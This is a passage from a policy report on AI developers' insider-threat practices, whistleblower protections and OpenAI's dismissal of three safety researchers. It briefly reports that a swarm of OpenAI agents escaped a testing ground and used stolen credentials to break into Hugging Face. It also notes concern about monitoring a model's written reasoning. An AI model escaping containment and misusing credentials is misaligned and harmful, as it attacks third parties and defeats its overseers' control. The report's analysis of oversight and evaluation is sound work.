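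The memorandum does not mention whistleblowers, and the carve-out in Obama's 2011 order probably would not cover a vetting partnership. If an agency told a company that an engineer was a risk for having complained to Congress, the engineer would have to look to other laws for protection.

An AI developer that obtains a facility clearance for classified work must run an insider-threat program, like any other cleared contractor. The rule is aimed at cleared staff, but a company that has already hired investigators and bought software to comply may decide to use them on other employees too.

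### Borrowed practices and mere resemblances

A company borrows directly from the government when it hires people from government or adopts its standards or wording. Other practices are similar only because any organization with secrets needs to control and record access to them. The table compares the main parts of the government program with developers' practices.

| Part | Government program | AI developers | Relationship |
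|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Use of authorized access to harm US security, whatever the motive | OpenAI names insiders alongside criminals and nation-states as sources of attack; companies' written definitions not researched | Resemblance |
| Staff vetting | Background investigations for clearance holders | Agencies may help willing companies vet staff; companies' own checks not researched | Direct borrowing, where a company accepts |
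| Coworker reporting | Yearly training, and a duty on clearance holders to report colleagues | Not researched | Not researched |
| Warning signs | Official lists that include grievances, odd hours, foreign contacts and unusual access | The complaint against Alfozan cites visits to a restricted room and unusual searches; companies' own lists not researched | Resemblance |
| Monitoring | Software that records activity on every classified network | Cameras and an internal AI tool supplied evidence at OpenAI; Anthropic added two-person approval for access to weights in 2025 | Mostly resemblance |
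| Response | A hub refers cases to managers, security offices, inspectors general or the FBI | OpenAI fired Alfozan and reported its findings to the FBI | Resemblance |

The clearest direct link between government insider-threat programs and AI developers is shared wording. RAND used the government's term "insider threat" in recommending such programs, and developers then used RAND's security levels. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, also joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024. He brought experience of protecting secrets, but his appointment does not show that OpenAI adopted the NSA's approach to whistleblowers.

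The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun putting sensitive projects in "tents", so that only employees admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. Intelligence agencies call this compartmentation. The employees' account of the shared repository suggests that OpenAI applied it unevenly.

Most of the OpenAI evidence in the table comes from a single criminal case. The case shows that the company could review camera footage and link an employee to particular searches, but not whether it monitors everyone continuously, as agencies must on classified networks. Most companies would also report a suspected crime to the FBI after finding a hidden recorder, whether or not they followed a government model.

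### How a company differs from an agency

The same practice can have different effects in a company, which has no classification system, no inspector general and more freedom to fire people.

Federal officials may not lawfully classify information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment. They sometimes break this rule, but an employee can at least cite it. A company sets its own definition of confidential information, which may cover almost everything its staff learn. If an engineer has evidence that a model is dangerous, all of it may therefore be confidential under the company's rules.

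The lack of classification also helps employees. Someone who gives a reporter ordinary company information will usually face dismissal or a lawsuit, not prosecution under the Espionage Act. But stealing trade secrets is still a federal crime, and Ding was convicted of it. Without classification, a company also has no ready-made system for deciding who needs to see what, so it can easily leave its secrets open to everyone, as OpenAI's staff complained.

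AI developers have no inspector general, which mostly hurts whistleblowers, because a company's lawyers and personnel staff work for the company. If the insider-risk team finds a draft complaint, no outside official with powers similar to an inspector general's has a standing role in deciding who may read it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 29, 2026, could fill a small part of this gap. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. An employee who believes managers are ignoring a dangerous result could get support from the auditor or the committee.

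But these bodies are meant to check whether controls on models work, not whether managers treat employees fairly. The accord creates no legal requirement, and Trump said the companies should police themselves. OpenAI's staff had already taken their security warnings to the board, and some still felt that the company put speed ahead of security, so access to directors helps only if they are willing to overrule management.

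Employment law widens the difference. Federal agencies usually have to defend a firing, but most US companies can dismiss an employee at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but a company may still be able to remove a critic without calling that person an insider threat. The same freedom lets a company act quickly against a real danger. OpenAI, for example, had fired Alfozan by the time he first appeared in court.

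A researcher fired by one developer can still apply to its rivals, while a federal employee who loses a clearance may be shut out of a whole field of government work. Researchers could lose some of this advantage if government agencies helped with vetting and gave several companies the same adverse judgment. The June memorandum neither provides for a shared list nor rules one out.

The government's warning signs are less reliable at AI developers because researchers there publish papers, speak at conferences and compare ideas with people at other companies, many of them abroad. Talking to outsiders is therefore less suspicious than it would be at the NSA, which helps whistleblowers. But the line between a permitted conversation and a leak is also less clear, so a manager can overlook one researcher's careless talk and punish another's. Spies benefit too, because a meeting with a foreign contact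 may look like routine work.

Money and foreign contacts were the signs that best separated spies from whistleblowers in government, but both work less well at an AI developer. Staff who hold shares in a fast-growing company may suddenly and legitimately become rich. Foreign-born engineers have families abroad, and foreign employers openly compete to hire them. The Saudi royal's offer to Alfozan could have been the start of espionage or a job offer from someone unusually well connected, and it is impossible to tell which from the messages alone. If a company copied the government's list unchanged, it would have to rely mostly on grievances, odd hours and searches outside one's own project, which are common to spies and whistleblowers.

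## Whether AI developers treat safety dissent as an insider threat

On October 1, 2026, a day after OpenAI's staff found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room, news broke that the company had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they replied that they had been doing their jobs. Their case raises the question of whether an AI developer can repeat the mistake critics see in the government program by treating people who press safety concerns like spies.

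### What would count as conflation

A developer could treat safety dissent like spying in its definitions, its investigations or its penalties. The clearest case would be a policy or training course that listed people who raise safety concerns as insider threats, much as a government official put Thomas Drake on a slide with killers and spies. A company could also have one team pursue dissenters and spies with the same methods, without checking whether a suspect had raised a concern. Or it could punish an employee who discussed a hazard with an outside evaluator as severely as one who sold a secret.

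Using the same team to investigate safety dissent and insider threats, or the same penalty to punish them, is weaker evidence that a developer equates the two than putting them in the same category. Few people at any company can read access logs, so the same investigators may have to handle both. Most employers also have no penalty harsher than dismissal, and they use it for offenses as different as theft and harassment.

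Safety staff can also break real rules. The best way to tell enforcement from retaliation is to compare their punishment with that of colleagues who broke the same rule for other reasons. If a company fired a safety manager for opening the wrong email but only warned a recruiter who did the same, the manager's views would be a likely explanation. Companies rarely publish disciplinary records, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison.

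### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked for an investigation by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

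OpenAI was soon under pressure both to stop leaks and to let outsiders see more. On September 1 The Information reported on security concerns over OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, including whether the company could still monitor the model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. That reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it. On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the summer's incidents (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

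Altman said on September 12 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. On September 29 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later.

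### What the researchers and OpenAI said

The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, cited sources who said OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI gave a vaguer explanation in public, saying that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

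The researchers answered on October 8 with social media posts and a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave three quite different accounts.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him the reason only orally, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." The letter also says that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

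Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove the access.

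Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Koch, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

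All three denied leaking to The Information. They also said that a rumor about a shared board-level memo was mistaken and that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found that the fired researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not give details or connect the firings to METR.

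### Weighing the two accounts

The researchers' accounts are much more specific than OpenAI's, and the company could check parts of them. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and Balesni's messages should show what his managers approved. But the three researchers chose which details to share, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private information or harming its position in a lawsuit.

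The researchers' statements are also consistent with OpenAI being partly right. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", but an employee can follow a workplace's habits and still break its written rules. Balesni acknowledged sharing edited documents, so he and OpenAI may simply disagree about which details were sensitive. If Wang's explanation is complete, it is harder to reconcile with her dismissal, because she reported her own mistake and security programs depend on employees doing so.

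The three alleged that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and denied abandoning its commitment to safety. Some evidence counts against the idea that the company punishes dissent generally. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for government help in slowing automated AI development. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI punished them for it. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, put employees on leave for signing a critical letter.

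Politicians have treated the case as one about whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers. The word fits the three only loosely, because Korbak's contact with METR was assigned work and none of them has described making a formal report of wrongdoing before the dismissals. They were specialists whose job was to find hazards and discuss them, sometimes with outsiders. An employer can lose patience with such people even if they have made no disclosure that whistleblower laws protect.

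The dismissals may still have frightened their colleagues. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". No survey of OpenAI's staff has tested this, but vague reasons probably increase fear, because employees who don't know which act got a colleague fired will avoid anything that might have been the reason.

### Comparison with the recording device

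Nobody has publicly reported that an insider-risk team handled the dismissals. OpenAI has advertised for insider-risk investigators, so it probably has staff who could have handled them. In its statement, the company mentioned a "thorough investigation" but did not specify whether these staff, the personnel department or lawyers carried it out. Many companies have a guard walk employees to the door after any dismissal, so this is little evidence that an insider-risk team was involved.

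The table compares the case with that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting the recorder.

| | Recording device | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Unknown | METR for Korbak and outside safety groups for Balesni; nobody outside OpenAI by Wang's account |
| Content | Executives' private conversations | Communications about the Hugging Face incident, edited documents on monitoring models, and an executive's email |
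| Motive | Unproven, though prosecutors cite a Saudi recruitment effort | Safety work, by their account; OpenAI has not publicly alleged another motive |
| Authorization | Alfozan had no authority to use the room | OpenAI had given them the contacts or access, but the two sides dispute the limits |
| Sanction | Dismissal, a report to the FBI and a federal charge | Dismissal, with no public sign of a criminal referral |

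Authorization is the biggest difference. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can easily misjudge how much to tell it, but a misunderstood policy doesn't explain hiding a recorder in toilet paper. Alfozan's case also gives more reason to suspect a foreign recipient. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of anything similar.

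Dismissal was the only penalty the two cases shared. OpenAI's harsher response to the recorder suggests that it distinguished between them when it chose penalties.

In November, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded to the employees' complaints about lax security by saying that recent actions by the company's security program, which also guards against insiders, showed it "doing its job", AsiaOne reported. Her remark made it less clear whether the company treats safety dissent as an insider threat.

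Widmann did not list the actions. She most likely meant the response to the recorder, because the article opened with it. She may also have meant the tighter limits on access to sensitive work, or OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security in August. Her remark is too general to establish whether she also meant the three dismissals. If she did, OpenAI had placed safety researchers under a program against attacks by insiders, which would be good evidence that it treated safety dissent as an insider threat.

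### Whether contact with evaluators was the researchers' job

The case for the researchers is that METR could not examine the incident independently if it learned only what OpenAI had decided to release. It needed someone inside OpenAI who could explain the technical evidence and answer unforeseen questions. OpenAI gave Korbak that role. If it then fired him for being too open, his successor will have good reason to send every answer through a lawyer, and evaluators will learn less.

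Koch and the other two commentators, who support AI whistleblowers professionally, wrote that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Their wording leaves both the firings and the reason for them unconfirmed. OpenAI broke its promise only if the researchers shared the kind of information it had agreed to share.

Defenders of the dismissals can also argue, as the government does about leaks, that the harm from a disclosure does not depend on its motive. A technical secret that reaches an evaluator with weak security may soon reach a competitor or a foreign state. OpenAI's staff had also long asked for tighter access. When a company starts to enforce rules it had been lax about, many of the first people it catches will be loyal employees who were following the old habits.

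This is a strong argument for access rules and for quickly cutting off access when someone breaks them, but a weaker one for immediate dismissal. Employees can follow a rule only if they know it, and Korbak says OpenAI was still writing the rules for this investigation. The company could have warned him, narrowed his role or put another person on his calls with METR. Whether those steps would have been enough depends on what he shared, which METR and OpenAI know more about than they have made public.

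### Earlier disputes and other developers

OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said this was partly because he had told outsiders that he expected advanced AI to become a government project, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter protesting confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns.

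Companies can also remove critics without mentioning security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied, and said the firing was unrelated to her objections. If the objections were the real reason, a reform that covered only insider-risk teams would not have helped her.

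In January 2021, Google locked the account of Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after its systems detected that someone had used an account to send thousands of files outside the company. News reports said Mitchell had been using a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated her colleague Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left the month before, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google fired Mitchell in February, citing the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data.

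The alert was reasonable, since almost any security team would investigate one about thousands of files. But Mitchell's case shows that gathering evidence for a complaint can become a security offense at an AI company, as it can in government. Her complaint was about discrimination, not dangerous models, and Google may have changed its practices since.

Evidence from other developers is more limited. Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking in early 2025, but nothing public suggests that they had raised safety concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticize it, and promised not to enforce those agreements against people with safety concerns. Such agreements can keep people quiet even if the company doesn't monitor them. Neither example shows how a company's security staff would treat an employee who took a safety warning outside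 the company.

### Legal limits on insider-risk programs

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers from preventing some of their safety staff from reporting certain dangers, or retaliating against those who do. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate.

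An insider-risk team could therefore break the law by getting a safety researcher fired for a protected report to the attorney general. But METR, a private organization, is not on the list of recipients, so the law probably would not protect information that Korbak gave it. The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself.

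SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for their safety staff. The law doesn't prohibit monitoring software from recording what those employees type before they use the channel, so a company could comply and still identify them.

A 2016 federal trade-secrets law adds a narrower protection for employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But many AI hazards break no law, and evaluators are not officials and usually not lawyers.

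The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not illegal. It also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Under the bill, staff who warned about OpenAI's lax access controls would have had a stronger claim to protection if the company had punished them.

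The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest proposal before Congress. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered a nearly identical version, which would also protect contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals would bar employers from requiring workers to agree in advance to private arbitration. A court case can reveal how insider-risk investigators first came to suspect someone, which arbitration usually keeps secret.

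Like the statutes that protect federal employees, all these protections apply mainly after an employer has punished someone, so they do little to limit monitoring.

### Design remedies

A developer can fix much of this itself, starting with how it defines "insider threat." The government's 2012 policy is so vague about "harm" that officials have stretched the word to include embarrassment. A company could limit the term "insider threat" to stealing, exposing or sabotaging listed assets, such as model weights, unpublished training methods and users' data, and say explicitly that criticism doesn't count. Someone will eventually steal something that isn't on the list, but the company could still punish them under its ordinary rules.

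Staff also need to know what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The company could list what an evaluator may see and name a manager who must answer requests for anything more within a day or two. If this had been in place in October, Korbak could have asked before sharing, and OpenAI could have pointed to the rule he broke.

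An exemption for whistleblowers is only useful if someone can enforce it. Federal employees can't sue under the exemption in Obama's 2011 order, but a company could write one into its employment contracts, which a court could enforce. To avoid another gap in the government's version, the contract should protect the reasonable steps that lead up to a report, such as searching for records and copying a few of them. It should also name the evaluators the company has hired as permitted recipients. A spy would gain little from claiming this protection, because he would have to show that the material went only to permitted recipients.

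Confidential complaints need a channel that the company doesn't monitor. At the Food and Drug Administration, software captured scientists' draft complaints along with everything else on their screens. An outside firm could run a reporting line that an AI developer's employees reach from their own phones and computers, and the developer could agree not to record who uses it. A thief might try to send secrets through the same line. Limiting submissions to a few megabytes would allow a complaint with supporting documents but block the weights of a large model. A one-page research secret would still fit, so the outside firm would have to protect what it received.

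Investigators should not also decide the punishment. The Commerce Department's threat unit opened inquiries into its own critics, and for years nobody outside the unit stopped it. At an AI developer, security staff could collect the facts while someone outside the accused employee's chain of command decided whether the conduct was protected. That person would rule before any dismissal and give the employee written allegations, which Korbak says he never received. A board committee could do this in most cases, but a retired judge or outside arbitrator would be better when a complaint concerns directors or senior executives.

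Independent review takes time, and a real spy could use that time to copy more files. The company should therefore be able to suspend an employee's access immediately, provided that the employee is still paid and the suspension has a firm deadline. The FBI's long unpaid suspensions show why both protections matter.

A lack of figures makes both the government program and the companies' programs hard to judge, and publishing outcomes would address that. Each year a developer could report how many employees its insider-risk team investigated, how many the team cleared, how many the company dismissed, and how many in each group had recently raised a safety concern. In a small safety team, exact numbers could identify people, so the company might publish ranges and show the full files to an outside auditor. The auditor could then check whether safety staff received harsher penalties than other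 employees who broke the same rules.
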